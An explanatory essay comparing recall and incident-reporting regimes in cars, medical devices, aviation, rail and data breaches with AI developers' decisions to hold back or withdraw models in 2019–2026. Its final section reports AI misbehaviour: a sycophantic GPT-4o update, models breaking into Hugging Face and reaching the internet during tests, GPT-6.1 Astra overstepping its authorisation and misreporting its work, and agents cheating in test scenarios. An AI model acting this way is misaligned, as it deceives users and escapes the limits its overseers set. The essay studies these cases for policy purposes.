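*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 listed companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies took longer to recall a device when their chief executive owned a larger share of the company, especially when the defect was severe. In one comparison, a stake two percentage points higher was associated with 26 more days of delay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*.

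This finding conflicts with the expectation that ownership makes executives careful, since a large shareholder should want to act quickly if delay makes the eventual loss worse. Perhaps these executives were betting they could avoid a recall altogether. The researchers matched similar cases and tested for reverse causality, but chief executives with large stakes are often founders, and founder-led companies may differ in ways these checks miss.

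The makeup of a company's board also seems to affect recall decisions. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, analysed 4,271 medical recalls by 92 listed companies from 2002 to 2013. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards, according to University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. This was a 35% reduction, which implies a wait of about 80 days under an all-male board. Companies with female directors also announced 120% more minor recalls, which companies can more easily avoid. One woman was not enough to speed up the serious recalls, but European Pharmaceutical Review's *Female directors are quicker to recall defective medicinal products, finds study* reports that even one made a difference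 to minor recalls.

The study compared each company with itself over time, so fixed differences between companies cannot explain the result. But a company that appoints women to its board may also be tightening its governance in other ways, and those changes could account for the faster recalls.

Consumer-product companies were 77% more likely to issue a recall in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure, according to Carrier Management. This may be because new chief executives can blame the fault on a predecessor, while longer-serving ones may have approved the product themselves, or because new ones review old problems more thoroughly. Either way, whether customers hear about a hazard seems to depend partly on who is in charge, which is hard to reconcile with companies applying a consistent safety standard of their own.

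### Why voluntary and ordered recalls are hard to compare

In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) compared voluntary and involuntary recalls, using every recall by companies selling passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls, partly because they learned less deeply when a recall was forced on them. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of models.

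This is the best statistical argument for leaving recalls to manufacturers, but it depends on the study's measure of learning, which was a fall in later involuntary recalls. A carmaker can reduce involuntary recalls by building safer cars, but also by agreeing to recalls sooner, before NHTSA gets involved. Earlier recalls help drivers, but they don't mean the cars are better engineered.

In the chronologies, recalls under pressure were also slower in every year from 2009 to 2018 except 2016. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy suggest that NHTSA steps in after a manufacturer has delayed. But part of the gap must come from the kind of case. When a supplier reports a weak batch of bolts, the carmaker recalls the cars and NHTSA has no reason to intervene, so the cases left for the regulator are the disputed and expensive ones.

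The labels also differ between sources. The chronology data use NHTSA's own record of whether the agency influenced a recall, while the news study counts any recall as involuntary if NHTSA had opened an investigation first. Very few recalls in either group followed a formal legal order.

The most serious gap is the defects that never led to a recall at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 dangerous defects:

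| Type of defect | Number | Outcome | Days to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and cheap to fix | 60 | Manufacturer recalls voluntarily | 100 |
| Disputed or expensive | 20 | Manufacturer recalls under pressure | 500 |
| Never reported | 20 | No recall | None recorded |

A researcher would find 80 recalls with an average delay of 200 days, and voluntary recalls would be five times as fast as mandatory ones. If there were no regulator and manufacturers stopped recalling the disputed products, the average delay would fall to 100 days and every remaining recall would be voluntary. The industry would have improved by the usual measures, even though 40 dangerous products would be in use instead of 20.

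In preliminary work on China's car market, Geng and Shi (2024) used text analysis to argue that manufacturers there recall far too few vehicles. In their model, stronger regulation always makes a recall more likely, while the effect of market pressure depends on how likely anyone is to detect the defect. Whether manufacturers recall too few vehicles is the right question to study, but any estimate of how many recalls there should have been is necessarily uncertain.

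### Firestone and the TREAD Act

Studies of hundreds of recalls also give a minor fault in 50 cars the same weight as one that kills hundreds of people. Firestone's recall in August 2000 covered 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use, many of them on Ford Explorers. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths in crashes involving the tyres.

Ford and Firestone disputed the cause, and the studies suggest that delay is likely in such cases. Ford blamed the tyres, while Firestone pointed to the Explorer's handling and the low tyre pressure Ford recommended. Firestone also told Congress that it had not treated injury claims as a measure of tyre performance, so it had evidence of a pattern in its legal and financial records but did not use it to look for a defect. The insurance data that NHTSA had neglected came from State Farm, where a researcher sent the agency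 a list of 21 tread failures in 1998.

The first recall was too small. In May 2001 Ford announced that it would replace about 13 million more Firestone tyres at its own expense. Firestone said those tyres were safe, but it recalled another 3.5 million that October after NHTSA made an initial finding that they were defective.

Congress had passed the TREAD Act less than three months after the first recall. Under the Act and NHTSA's 2002 rule, larger vehicle makers and tyre makers must regularly send the agency data on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims. Vehicle makers must also submit data on complaints and on reports from dealers and field staff. A company that runs a safety recall abroad on a product similar to one it sells in the United States must tell NHTSA within five working days. The Act raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from under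 $1 million to $15 million. It also made misleading the government about a defect that had caused death or serious injury punishable by up to 15 years in prison, with an exemption for people who corrected their reports within a reasonable time.

A company must report the raw figures whether or not it believes its product has a defect. Under this rule, Firestone could not have withheld its claims data on the ground that claims were a poor measure of tyre performance.

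### The General Motors ignition switch

The next major test of the law went badly. In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine and power steering cut out, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other small cars.

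GM knew by 2005 that Cobalts were stalling, and that December it sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that owners take heavy items off their key rings. According to the inquiry that GM's board commissioned from the former prosecutor Anton Valukas, GM's engineers had classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue. They did not understand that it also disabled the airbags, although GM had designed the cars that way. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the ignition switch authorised a stronger version without changing the part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see why only the older ones had the problem. An expert working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt discovered the change in 2013.

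GM began the recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars within two months. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told Congress that spring, "I cannot tell you why it took so long", and Astvansh and colleagues open their paper with her answer.

GM's average reflects none of this. At 160 days, it was the shortest of any large American, Japanese or German carmaker in the chronology data. Even the individual dates probably understate the delay. The longest interval for any GM recall in the data is 2,581 days, and counting back that far from February 2014 reaches only January 2007. The recorded starting point for the switch recall is therefore more than a year after GM's own bulletin about the key rings, unless that recall was one of the few excluded for lack of dates.

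Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate cover-up. Committees passed the problem along, and nobody took responsibility for it. Prosecutors were harsher about GM's conduct from 2012 on. In a September 2015 settlement, GM admitted that some of its staff had known by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that the company had not told NHTSA until February 2014. It paid $900 million. It had already paid NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum penalty, for missing the five-day deadline.

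NHTSA shared responsibility for the failure with GM. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that had not inflated in Cobalts and Ions, based on 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. The agency had much of the information that the TREAD Act was meant to provide, but a review panel decided that the information did not show a clear enough trend. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' early-warning data were complete and accurate.

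In December 2015, Congress passed the FAST Act, a transport law that raised the maximum penalty to $105 million. The law also lets the government reward employees and contractors of car companies, parts suppliers and dealerships who report safety violations. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the reward can be 10% to 30% of what the government collects. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Such a reward might have led someone at GM to report the switch in 2012, when people there knew what it did to the airbags. It would probably have made little difference in 2005, when the engineers who knew about the stalling considered it an inconvenience.

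## Voluntary, mandatory and mixed reporting schemes compared

In 2015, Congress created rewards for car workers who expose safety violations. American aviation has long encouraged workers to report their own mistakes by protecting them from punishment when they do. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the voluntary scheme that people most often suggest copying for AI.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

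In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead, and NASA has done so since 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone in aviation.

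Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and members of the public can all file reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting a flight in California on which another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. The controller had said to stay out of a restricted block of airspace, but Accascina understood the instruction as permission to enter and clipped the corner. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could have worse results for another pilot.

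NASA screens each report first. Under an earlier FAA guidance note on the scheme, *AC 00-46E* (2011), NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. It removes the names of people and companies and any other identifying details from all other reports (NASA, 2021), which then go into a public database. NASA date-stamps the slip bearing the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing.

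Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports, or anything it learns from them, to punish anyone. If the FAA discovers a mistake independently, for instance from radar, it can still put a violation on the pilot's record. But under its current guidance, *AC 00-46F* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days. According to NASA, this waiver applies only if the mistake was accidental and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

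ASRS has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that other sources had missed. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes voluntarily when doing so protects them. The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

ASRS is much weaker evidence about manufacturers. Its reporters are mostly individuals, and a pilot who admits to misreading an instruction does not have to recall a product or delay a sale. For Boeing, reporting the disabled warning on the 737 MAX meant admitting a fault in an aircraft it was still selling. Aircraft makers also remain subject to mandatory reporting under 14 CFR 21.3, whatever pilots tell NASA. The closest AI equivalent to an ASRS report would be an engineer reporting that a model got past its monitoring during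 a test, rather than a company deciding whether to release that model.

### The railways' version

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began testing a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), in 2007. NASA again collects the reports and removes the names. A team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors at each railway then looks for the cause and recommends a remedy. By August 2022 only 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). These railways employed about 23% of eligible workers, but they included none of the seven largest freight railways.

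Any pilot can report to NASA's ASRS without the airline's agreement, but railway workers can report to C3RS only if their railway has chosen to join by signing an agreement with the FRA and any unions. The railway must also promise not to discipline workers for the mistakes they report, while the ASRS waiver covers only penalties from the FAA.

GAO asked 14 railways why they had not joined, and some gave several reasons.

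| Reason for not joining | Railways (of 14) | Officials' reply |
|---|---|---|
| They had their own reporting systems | 10 | Other railways cannot learn from those reports |
| Concerns about limits on discipline | 6 | Better education about the scheme's purpose would help |
| Reports arrive too slowly | 5 | NASA waits at least 30 days to protect identities, but passes on urgent warnings sooner |
| Doubts about confidentiality | 5 | No known breach has occurred |

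The complaint about speed is fair, since a company can act on a report to its own hotline the same day. Participating railways also found that many reports had too little detail to be useful, including one that read only "I was speeding". The objection about discipline is weaker, because the scheme could limit protection for repeat offenders, as ASRS does. Confidentiality is a real problem at small railways, where colleagues can easily guess who filed a report.

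In February 2023 a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the largest freight railways promised to join C3RS. Two and a half years later none had fully done so, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started partial trials. The FRA set up a working group to settle the railways' objections, but ended it after two years because the talks had reached an impasse. By contrast, carmakers had kept their 1969 promise of free repairs in most cases.

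Even where a large railway did run a trial, workers were slow to trust the trial. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covered three sites at one company. Workers doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that the company would refrain from disciplining them. The railway had dropped other safety initiatives after a year, and it had initially planned to run this trial for only 12 months.

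The reluctance to join C3RS is a pity if the scheme works as well as the FRA's figures suggest. CBS News reports that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways and by 3% elsewhere. But railways that volunteer may already be more committed to safety, so C3RS probably accounts for only part of the difference.

### What changes when the law requires a report

Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The states acted at different times and wrote different rules, so comparing them offers a rare chance to measure what a legal duty to report adds.

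*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses yearly figures on identity-theft reports that the Federal Trade Commission has published since 2000. For each state that adopted a rule, Kesari constructed a "synthetic" version, a weighted average of states without the rule. Kesari chose the weights to make the synthetic state's identity-theft rate match the real state's as closely as possible before the rule took effect. Any gap between the two rates that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the rule.

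| Rule | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Notify the state attorney general or another regulator | −9.58% |
| Notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Notify consumers by a fixed deadline | −9.32% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.40% |
| Report stolen encrypted data if the thief could decrypt it | −11.46% |
| Report breaches even if the company thinks the risk is low | +4.91% |

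Many states had exempted encrypted data from their laws without addressing cases where a thief also took the encryption key. The second-to-last row shows the effect of closing that loophole. Wei and Heim give somewhat larger falls, 10.1% for notifying attorneys general and 13.1% for the encryption rule, but their figures may come from an earlier version of the study.

These results support mandatory reporting, but they don't show directly that companies became more careful. Identity theft might have fallen because companies protected data better, or because victims had time to freeze their credit. Kesari thinks the results mostly favour the second explanation. The encryption rule fits the first explanation better, since California's legislators had hoped it would persuade companies to encrypt their data. The distinction matters for AI because people can do little to protect themselves from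 a dangerous model after hearing about it, but a regulator or another developer might be able to act on the warning.

The figures also have weaknesses. They count only reported identity theft, and about 20 years is a short period for this method. If national companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, the comparison states benefit too and the study underestimates the effect.

Other studies partly disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler found that states' first breach laws reduced neither breaches nor identity-theft reports. Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015 and a different method, also linked notifying regulators to less identity theft, but their results for encryption rules and deadlines were the opposite of Kesari's. The evidence for the benefit of notifying regulators is therefore stronger than the evidence for the larger estimated benefit of closing the encryption loophole.

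The increase in the last row of the table is a reason not to require companies to report everything. Kesari suggests that if a company can avoid a public notice by showing that the risk is low, it has a reason to investigate properly and to improve its security beforehand. Alternatively, more notices may simply have led more people to report thefts, though Kesari finds little evidence of that.

A reporting duty also achieves less if companies can argue about what it covers. Wei and Heim cite a 2005 study by Pecht and colleagues of how carmakers responded to unclear NHTSA requirements for handing over documents about defects. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests in misleading language, or insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. This account describes particular investigations,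 so it doesn't show how common such evasion was. The TREAD Act leaves less room for evasion because it requires raw figures.

### Separate channels for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few schemes both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. People are more willing to describe a mistake if the recipient cannot punish them and will remove their names. A regulator investigating harm needs to know who was involved and to have the power to demand more information. If one office does both jobs, the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports.

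They therefore suggest building several schemes, each with one aim. Aviation already does this. The FAA enforces mandatory rules but also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, NASA runs ASRS, and the NTSB investigates accidents. Separate channels also reach people who know different things. A study of aircraft hitting wildlife found that one system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details to reports others had already filed.

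A drawback of the separation is that once NASA removes a company's name, readers of the public database can't see when the same company keeps making the same mistake. Too many channels can also scatter information. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

Wei and Heim chose their nine industries for their well-developed reporting, so the review is more useful for understanding how schemes work than for estimating how often they fail. It also doesn't weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits. Still, the case for separate channels is persuasive, and the contrast between aviation and rail suggests that a neutral recipient helps but is not enough to make a scheme succeed.

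### The case for a mixed system

The usual proposal is to make reports of serious harm compulsory and to protect people who voluntarily report near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes adding a third channel for the public, including journalists and watchdog groups. Each channel covers a gap in the others, since companies may hide serious harm if reporting is voluntary, a law cannot list every near miss worth knowing about, and outsiders may notice problems that a company has missed or ignored.

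Mandatory reports supply most of the data in some systems. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. But a scheme limited to serious harm would miss most of the incidents that could offer lessons. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, has proposed a voluntary, confidential scheme for AI near misses, based on aviation's. It would complement AI laws, which mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

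Railways combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. They must report deaths immediately by telephone, and each month they must report injuries and any accidents that caused damage above a set amount ($11,300 in 2022). C3RS, the voluntary scheme, accepts only less serious events, so nobody can use it to avoid responsibility for an accident. Even so, some review teams spent much of their meetings debating whether a worker qualified for protection instead of working out what had gone wrong.

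For the mandatory half, Wei and Heim suggest reporting in stages. A company would send a brief notice soon after discovering a serious incident, then add details as it investigates. This would ease the trade-off between speed and certainty that the FAA faced in 1970.

### Objections

A mixed system could produce more reports than anyone can read. The FDA's backlog of malfunction reports shows that this risk is serious, and AI products have far more users than pacemakers do. Sending near misses to a separate body would at least keep them from delaying the response to serious harm. That body could also look for patterns without investigating every report, but would still need enough staff.

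Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence in lawsuits. In a survey of doctors, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some companies keep fewer records because they expect to be sued, much as a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Lawmakers could protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes, as they have for pilots. Victims could still sue using other evidence. Blanket immunity for companies would be much harder to justify, because it could leave victims without compensation.

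Close cooperation can also make a regulator too sympathetic to the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. House investigators thought the FAA had grown too close to Boeing, and Wei and Heim warn that voluntary schemes could create similar relationships in AI. Leaving the scheme to industry would not solve this. The Linux Foundation's 2026 proposal, discussed in CircleID, would have companies share information about AI failures, mainly security incidents, through a scheme called SAFE. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers", and no public body would have NASA's role. Accascina, who supports the proposal, thinks individual reports should stay confidential but the lessons should normally be public.

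The most serious doubt about a voluntary scheme is whether competing AI developers would take part. They have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators would need, and a report about a near miss could help a rival or embarrass the company before a launch. Removing names would give them little protection, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved, as can happen at a small railway. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

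The railways' experience suggests that developers should not be able to veto their employees' reporting. Lawmakers could let employees report near misses to a neutral body without their employer's agreement, and forbid the employer to punish them for it. That would be closer to ASRS than a scheme in which companies choose whether to join. But one of the main reasons pilots use ASRS is that the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licences, so protection from dismissal and lawsuits would probably matter more to them.

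Pilots also know that a controller may have seen their mistake, which gives them another reason to report it first. A reader commenting on the CircleID article pointed out that AI regulators have no equivalent of radar. If a model nearly escapes its controls during an internal test, the developer's staff may be the only people who know.

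## When AI developers have held systems back or withdrawn them

Almost everything the public knows about AI release holds comes from the companies that decided on them. No American authority collects chronologies of these holds the way NHTSA does for car recalls. These are the main decisions that developers have announced.

| Date | Developer | Decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Published only the smallest version of GPT-2 | Nine months until the full version |
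| April 2025 | OpenAI | Withdrew an update to GPT-4o | Update in use for about four days |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Delayed a model with public weights | About three weeks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Two to four months, depending on the starting date |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
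| September 2026 | OpenAI | Dropped GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model and held back some others | At least six weeks for the training, open-ended for the rest |

### Before 2026

OpenAI wrote in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released the model in stages. It published the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had worked with four outside research groups and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The hold had lost most of its effect by then, because two computer science graduates at Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August. Little harm followed, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. But nobody knew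 in February how people would use such a model, and OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it was not yet selling anything.

By 2025 OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April that year, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. Users posted the conversations online, where anyone could see the fault. OpenAI, which hosted the model itself, began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and finished in about a day.

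*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to launch the update it later rolled back. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and people who tried the update liked it, so the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such problems block future launches.

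That July OpenAI delayed, for the second time that summer, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. He had attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result that would improve the model, so safety explains only part of the wait. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, after testing copies of the model it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible. The extra care made sense because published weights cannot be withdrawn.

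PhoneArena contrasted this with Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" in the same week, after an update meant to make it less "politically correct". xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later.

### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a full safety report without putting the model on general sale. That report, the *System Card* (2026), gives the model's hacking skill as the main reason for holding it back. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this skill to fix software, but Anthropic feared that it would also speed up attacks if anyone could buy access.

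On 7 April 2026 the company therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the scheme began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for them. It later added more organisations, many of which supply code that governments and other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

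The company planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and later release models as capable as Mythos Preview, once it could detect and block their most harmful answers. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the chosen partners, quoted this plan and accepted it because he found the risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

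The length of the public's wait is debatable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts from February, when the company first had models of this class, to June, when it released them with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the version Anthropic's staff started using on 24 February was an early one, and finishing and testing it would have taken some of those months anyway. Counted from the April announcement, the hold lasted about two months.

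No law required any of this, and a footnote in the system card makes clear that Anthropic's own safety framework did not either. Under that framework, the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model was low. To its credit, Anthropic used its judgement to go beyond its written rules and hold Mythos back, but those rules would not have stopped it from selling the model in April.

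Mythos is also a harder test of a developer's judgement than most, because the victims of a wave of hacking would mostly have been strangers whom Anthropic had little financial reason to protect. Anthropic did benefit from putting its best model in front of some of the world's largest technology companies and from the great deal of attention this attracted. It also avoided running the model for millions of users, at a time when it priced the model at $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. These benefits make it impossible to say how much Anthropic gave up overall, though it would not have needed to wait until June for publicity alone.

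Outsiders could check how dangerous Mythos was more easily than how long Anthropic had delayed its release. Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups for testing, including government bodies, and its partners could see how many software flaws it found. But only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have been ready to sell the model. In October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders gained a head start of perhaps half a year.

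Anthropic held Mythos back from wide internal use for 24 hours to check that the model would not damage its systems. The company had never before reviewed a model's behaviour at that stage. The model passed, but Anthropic later described reckless actions by early internal versions, and faults in its safety procedures that it found only after staff had begun using the model.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it dropped

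OpenAI paused work on some of its models twice in the late summer of 2026 to prevent harm during development. On 18 August, a month after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

The September pause was broader. It ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Siasat Daily quoted OpenAI as promising at the time to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". However, the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* described a halt only to training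 on tasks that involve external tools.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they can escape. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could verify these changes if OpenAI gave them access. Outsiders would have more trouble judging whether the pause was long enough, because OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough to resume.

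During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, that the model was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help, but more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It also continued working without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

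Jain described a trade-off between overstepping and what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model stops at every obstacle and so is of little use. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, apparently because it overstepped more readily. The Siasat Daily reported that OpenAI had delayed the model's release, but other outlets reported that it had abandoned the release, which fits its stated plan to work on the safety of more capable successors instead.

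Withholding the model did have drawbacks for OpenAI. The company had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It announced that it would not do so the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new products. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month and which behaved better. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and promised others soon.

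Self-interest could also have led OpenAI to the same decision. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and the customers who pay for it suffer most of the harm. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when politicians of both parties were calling for limits. However, announcing that its newest model is more deceptive than the last one is poor publicity for OpenAI.

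Nobody outside OpenAI can check its judgement of a model they have never used. The *Free Press Journal* pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse.

By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which outsiders can test. The security start-up Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. The result suggests OpenAI may have corrected the faults for which it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the hold delayed a better product by a few weeks. However, cheating on a task is not quite the same as exceeding one's authority, and only OpenAI could run the same scenarios on the older model.

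### Selected users, or safer training data

Google also restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first in a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. Outsiders can therefore measure a restricted model if the developer lets them, but it is harder to establish why the developer restricted it. A company worried about misuse would start with a small group of users, but so would one that was short of computing power or wanted to favour its best customers. Anthropic published a detailed account of the hacking skills that led it to restrict Mythos. Without a similar account, a restricted release is weak evidence of caution.

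The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous instead of holding it back. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

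Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking skill and permanently released the rest to everyone. Removing the data still has an advantage over the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which work only while Anthropic runs the models on its own computers. Someone who downloads Moonshot's model cannot restore the missing hacking knowledge by switching off a safeguard, though a skilled user could train it back in. Anyone with enough computing power can now check the 81% figure, but not the 90.5% figure, because Moonshot has not published a version trained on the full data.

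### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic went further at the end of November, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and described steps the company was already taking on its own. It had delayed the general release of some models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable.

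Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has paused the release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News described the pause more broadly, as covering the general release of new advanced models, which seems to conflict with the company's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the held models had not met the standards that the company considers necessary for more capable systems, and Anthropic separately limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. Fable 5.2 was evidently not among the held models, but none of these reports names them, so readers can't tell how much better they are or how much money Anthropic is losing by not selling them.

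The training delay, which is better documented, applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei said it was mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. There had been no security incident or credible concern about one, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with the number due to pass 100. It also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects continued, and the company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

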